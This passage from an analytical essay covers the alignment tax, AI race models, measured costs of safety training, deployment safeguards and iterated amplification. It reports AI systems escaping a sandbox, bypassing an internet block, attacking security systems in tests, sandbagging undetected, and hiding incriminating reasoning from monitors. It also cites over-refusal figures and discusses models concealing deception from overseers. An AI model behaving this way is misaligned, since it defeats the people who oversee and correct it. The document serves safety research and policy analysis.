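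Christiano thought people's behaviour would affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance. But he also thought increasing research by 10% would be incredibly cheap, while changing people's behaviour by as much would be an enormous undertaking. This is a practical reason to rely more on the design and less on the people who use it.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a small mathematical model of such competition. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

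c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1 and any disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level.

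Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. The leader chooses safety s₁ and the follower s₂. To win, the follower has to give up enough safety to make up for its lower capability:

s₂ < s₁ − D

If it wins this way, its expected value is just under s₁ − D, its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s₁ and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of s₁(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

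s₁ − D > s₁(1 − e), which simplifies to s₁ > D / e

The leader can maintain safety of at most D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, it builds its AI with a safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity, e, doubles the maximum safety to 0.4. The follower builds nothing in either case, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader cut its precautions.

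In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and disasters are less likely. When µ is close to 0, in the only equilibrium, no team takes any precautions. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Additional teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is fairly high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

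Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Adding the alignment tax to the model

A team in the original model always gives up one unit of its score for each unit of safety. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, lets this price vary. If t is the tax rate, a team's score becomes c − ts. The follower now has to choose a safety level below s₁ − D/t to win, and the same reasoning as before gives the leader an affordable safety of

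s₁ = D / (te)

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, cutting t from 1 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.8. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 20%, even though the teams are just as hostile and the leader is no further ahead.

Complete safety becomes viable when t is at most D/e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the tax must be no larger than the lead, which is essentially Hubinger's 2020 standard of training competitiveness. At e = 0.5, the tax can be up to twice the lead. The extension therefore defines "nearly as good" precisely, but the threshold depends on how closely matched and how hostile the developers are.

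A lower tax also helps in the versions of the model where teams have less information. Dividing every score by t does not change who wins, so cutting the tax to a quarter has the same effect as multiplying every capability by four. One can then use Armstrong and colleagues' method to calculate the chance of disaster, here with e = 1 and µ = 1:

| Teams and what they know | Tax rate 1 | Tax rate 0.25 |
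|---|---|---|
| Two teams, no capabilities known | 50% | 0% |
| Two teams, each knows its own | 67% | 8% |
| Two teams, all capabilities known | 67% | 23% |
| Five teams, no capabilities known | 80% | 20% |
| Five teams, each knows its own | 83% | 33% |
| Five teams, all capabilities known | 83% | 45% |

The lower tax reduces the chance of disaster in every row, but that chance is still 45% with five well-informed teams. With more teams, the leader's advantage over the runner-up tends to be smaller, so even a fairly low tax can be too much.

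### Assumptions behind the result

The model is useful for showing which changes would help and why, but its percentages don't predict anything about real companies, because nobody knows how to measure D, e or t on its scale. Its most important assumption is that the first AI settles everything. Christiano expected a world with many AIs of nearly equal ability, where being first would not settle everything. The growth example fits that world better, and in that example a small tax matters because its effects add up over time.

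Another assumption is that every team knows how dangerous its AI is. Suppose D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, so that the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If the follower thinks both projects are half as dangerous as they are, it becomes more willing to take the lead, and the safety level the leader can maintain falls back to 0.2, which cancels the benefit of lower enmity. Teams that disagree about the danger could therefore end up in a much worse race than teams that agree about it, even if there is little enmity between them.

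Enmity can also differ between pairs of teams. An American company might not mind much if another American company succeeded first, but be very reluctant to let a Chinese company do so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The higher the enmity, the less a given lead will improve safety, so the rivals who most need agreements will also find them hardest to reach.

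### Leaders with time to spare

Short leads weaken a common reply to the competition argument, which is that a responsible leader can simply use its lead to be careful. The reply is consistent with the model, in which safety rises with D. But according to Amodei, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

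In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new policy the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the model behaves the same way, because the amount of safety it can take on without being overtaken shrinks towards zero as its lead does. The change is also strong evidence for the third premise, because Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful.

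In the model, the old pledge might have been better for everyone else. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, a leader bound to complete safety would lose to a follower with a safety of just under 0.8, whereas a leader that competed would win with a safety of 0.2. The follower can be fairly careful against a bound leader because it only has to undercut a safety level that won't change. However, this works only if no third company is close behind. If several rivals were closely matched, they would race each other, and the careful company would have given up its lead for little gain in safety.

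Anthropic has nevertheless given up some of its lead. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until January, a delay of six weeks or more, to better protect its model weights and work on the model's alignment. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay may now lose as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

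The critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Its author still believes the company moved something in the schedule, because Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. This warning supports the second premise, and Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate its own virtue in a prospectus.

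The delay was also incomplete. Anthropic released new versions of its models on 9 November, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that its smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. But Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

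Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock-market debut. But the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier decision. *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." This is evidence against a crude version of the third premise, that companies never sacrifice anything for safety. They sometimes sacrifice weeks or months, but Anthropic's revised policy suggests that it would not be willing to fall behind.

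### Unsafe AI as a bad product

Developers also have commercial reasons to align their systems, since few customers want an agent that ignores their instructions or attacks strangers. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the race model, one reader expected that an AI would need at least some safety to be effective in the real world.

One can represent this in the model as a minimum safety level m, below which cutting corners brings no further advantage. Neither team would then go below m, and at maximum enmity the leader can afford

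s₁ = m + D

If customers have no use for an AI with a safety below 0.3, every developer has to reach at least that level. A leader with an advantage of D = 0.2 can then choose a safety of 0.5, instead of 0.2, without falling behind.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits this picture quite well. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, experimental models got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported later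 that month that OpenAI had tightened security and barred the models from the internet before resuming.

OpenAI also dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' late-September report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI stayed in the market, though, and in December it was expanding access to its Astra models to more developers and businesses, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

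These decisions are evidence that companies will stop when they notice a problem that could embarrass them or harm their customers, but much weaker evidence about problems nobody has noticed. A system that follows instructions until it has a chance to seize control would succeed in the market. So would Christiano's profit-maximising company, whose owners might be very pleased with it for years.

A company may also accept a risk that the public would not accept, even if it understands the danger perfectly. Suppose a shortcut would earn the shareholders of a $1 trillion company $15 billion, but add a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company and much else. The shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion, so the shortcut would look like a good investment to them, but this calculation leaves out everyone else's losses.

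### Making every developer pay

Governments can raise the minimum safety level above what the market requires. In the same two-team example, a regulator that enforced a minimum of 0.6 would let the leader raise its safety to 0.8, the same level that cutting the tax to a quarter would allow. The leader can exceed the legal minimum because its rival can no longer threaten to drop below it. Lowering the tax and regulating also help each other, since a lower tax makes a strict minimum easier for companies to accept and for governments to enforce.

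Armstrong and colleagues suggest some less formal ways to improve the outcome. Teams could merge, share discoveries, build trust or agree on common aims. Friendlier teams might also agree to move away from the equilibrium together. Armstrong and colleagues advise keeping capabilities secret in some races, but recognise that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He had thought this made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, setting common safety standards and limits on progress among companies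 in democratic countries, and seeking cooperation with authoritarian governments.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking on its own. It is also the least demanding of the three, since evaluators inside a company need not slow it down much. The other two demand more and depend on what others do, and Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without losing commercial advantage or America's lead. A company can sincerely want to slow down and still believe that it would lose too much by doing so alone.

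Dario Amodei's proposals of November 2026 give a rough idea of how much competition matters. He wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. That is four to six times as long as the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted on its own. Amodei describes the 14 days as a first experiment, so competition may not explain the whole difference. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

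OpenAI argues for shared rules even more directly. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without falling behind. OpenAI wants developers to agree on measures of progress and to show that they can reliably monitor a model before they build a more powerful one.

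Companies would also learn from such measures how close their rivals are, and in the race model that knowledge can increase the danger. The measures are more likely to help if developers also agree on what each must do at each threshold, as OpenAI proposes, and if somebody can check that they do it.

The agreement so far is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Because the accord has no penalties, a company could still gain an advantage by breaking it, though outside auditors could make violations easier to notice.

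According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei himself does not think voluntary action is enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. This is the fourth premise of the competition argument. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, with regulators able to block the training or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported on 1 December that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made American safety legislation more likely. Congress had not yet passed such a law.

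Amodei also hopes that competition can improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". Companies can adopt safety techniques that a rival publishes, which lowers the tax for all of them. They also compete for staff. When new employees say they joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore also draws other companies into a race to superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

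An American law would not stop Chinese developers. Amodei supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which might lengthen the American lead and allow more time for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead America has, so international coordination is probably necessary. If each 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days, a 6-month lead would be gone after two generations of models and a 12-month lead after four, unless Chinese developers waited too.

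## What safety has cost in systems built so far

In the race model, how safe a leading developer can be depends on an assumed tax rate. Researchers have measured parts of the real tax on language models, and their results range from the loss of two-thirds of a model's accuracy to a large improvement. Much of the variation comes from what they counted as safety, which drawbacks they included, and which unsafe system they used for comparison.

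### InstructGPT

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, credit Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax. A well-documented case followed a year later. GPT-3 could continue almost any text but often did not do what its user wanted, and an OpenAI team that included Christiano and Leike tried to fix this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team trained GPT-3 on the examples and trained another network to predict the rankings. They then used its predictions as the reward for further training, and called the result InstructGPT.

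The training lowered the model's scores on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of choosing sensible continuations (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. To reduce these drops, the team mixed in training steps on the original pretraining text. This improved the scores on every benchmark, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. The model now beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on the other three. The team also tried a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, but this greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

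The training itself was cheap. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. For the largest model, training on the examples took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, so together they added

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If the computation needed for an answer is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller model produced answers the contractors preferred with less than 1% of the computation, which makes its alignment tax about −99% by Leike's formula.

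But GPT-3, like any model fresh from pretraining, is a weak benchmark, because a careless developer could also use human feedback and stop rewarding honesty or harmlessness wherever they made the product less attractive. The −99% therefore mostly measures the value of following instructions. InstructGPT was still somewhat safer than GPT-3. It invented facts about half as often when it had to work from a given text, and produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful.

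### Safety training for reasoning models

Later studies better isolate how much safety training reduces a model's abilities, because they start from a model that is already useful. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model, on harmful requests paired with refusals. One set of 1,000 examples had a short, fixed line of thought before each refusal, and another set of 1,000 had long reasoning there instead. The researchers then tested the model's accuracy in mathematics and science and counted how many of 1,000 harmful prompts it answered harmfully.

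Training on the short refusals took about ten minutes on eight processors. It almost eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary model from which s1.1-32B was made scored 40.8%, so the safety training had more than cancelled the benefit of learning to reason. Training on the longer refusals reduced accuracy much less, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful prompts.

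Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from teaching a model to imitate others' writing. Safety examples usually come from people or another model, so learning them pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. They asked the model to restate each example in its own words and trained it on the restatements instead. With a smaller model and the short refusals, this prevented most of the damage.

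| Study and safety training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, reasoned refusals | 63.4% | 56.3% | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, short refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% | 55.1% | 1.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, restated refusals | 57.8% | 48.7% | 55.1% | 1.9% |

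The two studies averaged accuracy over different benchmarks, so their accuracy figures can be compared only within each study. Xie and colleagues also limited the length of answers, which may partly explain their figures. On one broad test of knowledge, their reasoning model scored 28.7% before any safety training, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 57.4%.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, thought that ordinary training changes far more of the network than refusing requires. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each table of weights W and learns a small correction to it:

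W′ = W + (α / r)BA

Here α sets the size of the correction, and B and A are narrow tables with r columns and r rows respectively. With r = 1, correcting a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights means adjusting 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. This method made models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did, and kept their reasoning close to its original level. Accuracy rose for the smallest model. The experiments did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The method also did not work on ordinary models that had not learned to reason. The proposed explanation is that a small correction does less damage to an ability that draws on many independent directions in the network.

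A third remedy deals with the conflict during training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning together and work out which change to the weights each goal calls for. Call these changes g_s and g_r. If they point in partly opposite directions, so that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method removes the part of the safety step that would undo the reasoning step:

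g_s′ = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

For example, if safety calls for (−1, 2) and reasoning for (1, 0), the corrected safety step is (0, 2).

The average score across mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the score on a knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3. These changes show no clear trend with model size. The average safety score of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0 to 92.8.

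Sun and colleagues describe the safety tax as effectively eliminated, but they compare their safer models with too weak a benchmark. The safer models received extra training in mathematics and coding, which a developer careless about safety could also give the original models. That training also protects only the abilities it covers. In tests that include many harmless requests resembling harmful ones, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of harmless requests, the safer version refused 22.33%, and the variant that achieved the headline safety scores refused 47.67%. The models would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday requests, but an assistant that refused even a tenth of them would lose customers.

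*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier remedies also reduced the loss but did not quite remove it. Its definition of the safety tax calls some loss of general performance inevitable. The smallest LoRA model got better at reasoning, which makes it a counterexample, at least on the abilities the study tested.

### Lost accuracy as extra computation

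Lost accuracy is easier to compare with other costs after converting it into computation. Suppose that:

- a company can check answers for free, as it sometimes can in mathematics and programming
- the model tries again when it fails
- every attempt costs the same
- every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever the problem

If the original model solves a share p₀ of problems in one attempt and the safer model succeeds with probability p₁, the safer model needs p₀/p₁ attempts per problem on average to solve the same share. Its tax is therefore

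p₀ / p₁ − 1

The tax is 63.4/56.3 − 1, or about 13%, with the reasoned refusals in *Safety Tax*. A company that spent $100 million a year running the original model would have to spend $113 million. With the short refusals, the tax is 95%, and the company would have to spend $195 million. Xie and colleagues cut the tax on their model from 212% to 19% by restating the refusals.

These estimates are probably too low, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. For much paid work, there is also no free way to check the answer. A law firm, for example, may not discover that an answer is wrong in time to ask again.

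### Safeguards around a deployed model

Developers also add safeguards outside the model, which add to running costs. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are networks that read a conversation and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

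When Anthropic introduced this version, it called the additional cost minimal and said the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the same company, that the computing overhead and the refusals had limited the system's viability for deployment. Even a developer that advertises its caution found a computing overhead of roughly a quarter hard to accept.

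They lowered the cost by reserving expensive checks for suspicious conversations. In one design, a small classifier read everything at about a third of the cost of a stronger one, and sent about 10% of conversations on to it. Taking the strong classifier's cost as 1, the average cost was

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The final system starts with a "probe", which applies a simple formula to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it needs hardly any extra computation. Anthropic estimates the total overhead at roughly 1%. For a company that spends $1 billion a year answering requests, the cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. The system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of testing on real traffic. Security also improved, with only one serious vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts.

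This is good evidence for Christiano's hope that research can lower the alignment tax, since the improved system adds less overhead and is harder to defeat. But the classifiers address a narrow problem. They stop users from obtaining certain information, and a misaligned AI could do great harm without discussing those weapons.

OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra addresses misaligned AI more directly. The company says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it checks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for customers, at a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. It warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the monitor can also halt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to approve an action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops.

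### Capabilities withheld from the public

Some safeguards keep a model's abilities from most customers. Astra can find unknown security flaws and build attacks that exploit them. The public version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write even a demonstration attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced functions.

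Figures for the preceding generation of models suggest how much a developer can withhold. OpenAI measures how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports a rate of 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was available only to approved users, and 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. When approved defenders used Sol without its outer filters, the rate rose only to 2%, so most of the refusals seem to come from the model's own training. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of refusals, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at this work.

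For an ordinary customer who needs these functions, the tax is close to the maximum. OpenAI loses less, since it can still sell the functions to approved customers, but it acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra's staggered release frustrated users and that Altman apologised for it. A rival willing to sell the same functions to anyone could try to win those customers.

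These restrictions are a drawback of safety but only loosely a drawback of alignment. A model that refuses to help a burglar is not trying to do what the burglar wants. It may be aligned with the company that trained it, or it may just have learned to refuse. Most of the studies of reasoning models also measured safety by refusals, so they are more direct evidence about the drawbacks of making a model obey its developer's rules than about the drawbacks of giving it good motives.

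### What the measurements leave out

All these figures measure what is given up to make systems behave well in ways that somebody can recognise. In the academic studies, other language models judged whether an answer was harmful, and in the InstructGPT study, people ranked the answers. Until there is a method for aligning systems whose work people cannot judge, nobody can measure what would be given up to align them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

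Astra's good test results do not guarantee that it is aligned. OpenAI designed tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. If those results reflect Astra's motives, it is much better aligned than its predecessor.

Yet OpenAI also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told it to underperform deliberately on an evaluation, their monitors did not detect it. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that it would probably not catch the model doing this covertly. These findings do not mean that Astra is deceiving anyone, but a company can pay for monitoring throughout a model's deployment and still be unable to rule out deception.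 None of the measured taxes covers ruling it out.

Figures such as 1.8% of pretraining computation also leave out most of the research that produced the safety methods, including salaries, abandoned experiments and months of testing. A company that can copy a published method avoids many of these costs, so the tax may be much lower for the second developer than for the first.

### Added development time

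Yudkowsky claimed in 2017 that aligning an advanced AI would add significantly to its development time. Early measurements seem to count against this claim. InstructGPT's final training runs used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, and the refusal training in *Safety Tax* took minutes.

Training time is a poor measure of development time, however. The InstructGPT team had to recruit and instruct contractors, collect tens of thousands of prompts and rankings, and find out why some of the model's abilities had become worse. Safety work has visibly delayed more dangerous systems. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections, and Anthropic has held back models for similar reasons. Much of this time went into security and preventing misuse, so only part of it was spent on alignment.

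The record to late 2026 is consistent with safety work causing longer delays as models become more capable, but there are too few cases to establish a trend. No one has built the same advanced system both carefully and carelessly to compare when each was finished. Delays of weeks are small compared with the years it takes to develop a new generation of methods, but they matter more when a developer's lead is only a few months. The delay would be much longer if aligning a superhuman system required a method nobody has yet discovered.

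### When alignment improves the product

When the alignment tax is negative, competition gives developers a reason to make their systems safer, even without a law or treaty. Customers preferred InstructGPT for ordinary commercial reasons, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that further alignment work was a more cost-effective way to improve existing models than making them larger. OpenAI likewise claims that Astra is better than Sol both at handling unsafe requests safely and at answering harmless ones.

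The researcher Michael Nielsen sees this commercial success as part of the problem. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. He worries less about an AI that escapes control than about the power that superintelligence would give to people. In his example, a member of a doomsday cult asks an AI model for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. One company's model may refuse, but armed forces and open-source developers may want models with fewer restrictions, and they can reuse the techniques that made the safe model work well.

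When users explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did, because training a model to follow instructions also makes it better at following bad ones. Developers can also use training to remove restrictions, and OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer risky requests from approved users. Removing restrictions can be very cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

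Nielsen considers what he calls the best sceptical response, which is that society will adapt as it has before. Governments can control the equipment used to make viruses and screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and AI can help them. He agrees that this should work in the short term, but fears that in the longer term AI will advance faster than institutions can respond, and that some weapons may be much easier to build than to defend against.

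Another reply follows from the argument for competitiveness. If companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, stopping alignment research might delay the dangerous capabilities but would not prevent them. People would then face both the misuse Nielsen fears and systems that nobody can control. On this view, alignment work is worthwhile if it removes more risk than it adds by making powerful AI arrive sooner.

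The reply is fairly strong for research that would determine whether a system can be controlled, but much weaker for research that mainly makes a chatbot more useful. Companies have good reason to pay for the latter themselves, so a researcher worried about catastrophe adds little by doing it and may speed up the race. Research on detecting models that hide their abilities is a better use of the same effort, because few customers would notice the improvement. But even if that research fully succeeded, Nielsen's cultist would still have a capable assistant if someone sold or leaked a model willing to help.

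## Whether systems trained this way can be made safe

Researchers have so far measured the drawbacks of making systems safe only on systems whose work people can still check, but the search claim also covers systems whose work they can't. For each learning technique developers use, researchers would need a safe counterpart that is about as useful, and a principled reason to trust it as systems grow. Good behaviour in today's tests isn't enough, because the tests may work only while testers understand what the system is doing.

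To count the alignment problem as solved, the essay *what is it to solve the alignment problem* requires, among other things, that people be able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligent AI from some such systems. It does not require an AI to which people would happily give unlimited power. According to AI Impacts, Christiano wants humans to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built it. That generation would then have to deal with its own successors.

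### Iterated amplification, step by step

Suppose a city has to decide whether to build a flood barrier for $80 million, and nobody on its staff can check all the engineering and hydrology. Iterated amplification would train an AI to answer such questions in rounds:

1. Developers train a first model, M₀, to imitate one person's answers to small questions, such as how high the river rose last spring.
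2. The person, now acting as overseer, takes the main question and splits it up. Copies of M₀ estimate the yearly chance of a serious flood at 2% and the damage at $300 million.
3. The overseer combines the answers. The expected damage is $6 million a year, or $180 million over 30 years, so the barrier looks worthwhile.
4. Developers train a new model, M₁, to give directly the answers that the overseer and the copies reached together. They use many different questions, so M₁ learns to do in one step what previously took a team.
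5. The overseer starts again with copies of M₁. This time the copy that estimates the chance of a flood does as well as a person with assistants. It takes into account a new reservoir upstream and lowers the estimate to 0.8%. The expected damage over 30 years falls to $72 million, and the overseer advises against the barrier.

Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M. Each round trains the next model to imitate the amplified version of the last one:

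Mₙ₊₁ ≈ Amp(Mₙ)

If every person in this process asks k questions, then Mₙ imitates a tree of

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

people. With ten questions each and six rounds, that is about 1.1 million people, although the real overseer never consults more than ten copies at once. Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

In another version, which Christiano described in 2018, the overseer and perhaps 20 copies of the AI score its actions, and training makes highly scored actions more likely. Each copy is as capable as the AI it judges. Each training step improves the AI only slightly, so the team as a whole should remain more capable than the AI.

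The team also has to make sure the AI behaves well in situations that did not come up in training, a task that Christiano said researchers understood less well than scoring. The team might invent situations that could lead the AI to misbehave, and try to make them indistinguishable from real ones. It might also examine how the AI reaches its decisions.

### Hubinger's assessment

Hubinger assessed the version that trains by imitation. Its outer alignment depends on whether one would be happy with the answers of an enormous tree of people. He saw reason for hope because all the deliberate effort in the tree comes from humans, whom developers can choose and instruct. But people who each follow sensible instructions could still accidentally carry out a harmful policy together.

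For inner alignment, Hubinger's version has the overseer inspect the model for deception whenever the developers update the copies the model is learning to imitate. The overseer uses those copies and tools for examining networks. It has to find deception early, since a deceptive model may start to hide its reasoning. The overseer is always at least as strong as the team the model is imitating, but the model may become stronger than that team by doing the same work more compactly. Hubinger thought the model had to become stronger than the team for training to be competitive. Even an overseer stronger than the model could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

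He suggested checking for myopia, a simpler property that would rule out deception. A myopic model chooses each answer only by how close it is to what the tree of people would say, regardless of the answer's later effects, so it has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone. Another option is to train the model directly to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance that it will cause a catastrophe.

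Hubinger expected imitation of human language to be competitive for tasks that mainly involve thinking, such as making decisions, but not for fine motor control. Training would become uncompetitive if models kept failing the inspections. The finished system would also fall short if some problems can't be broken into easier parts, because adding more people to the tree will not help if solving a problem takes an insight that none of them has.

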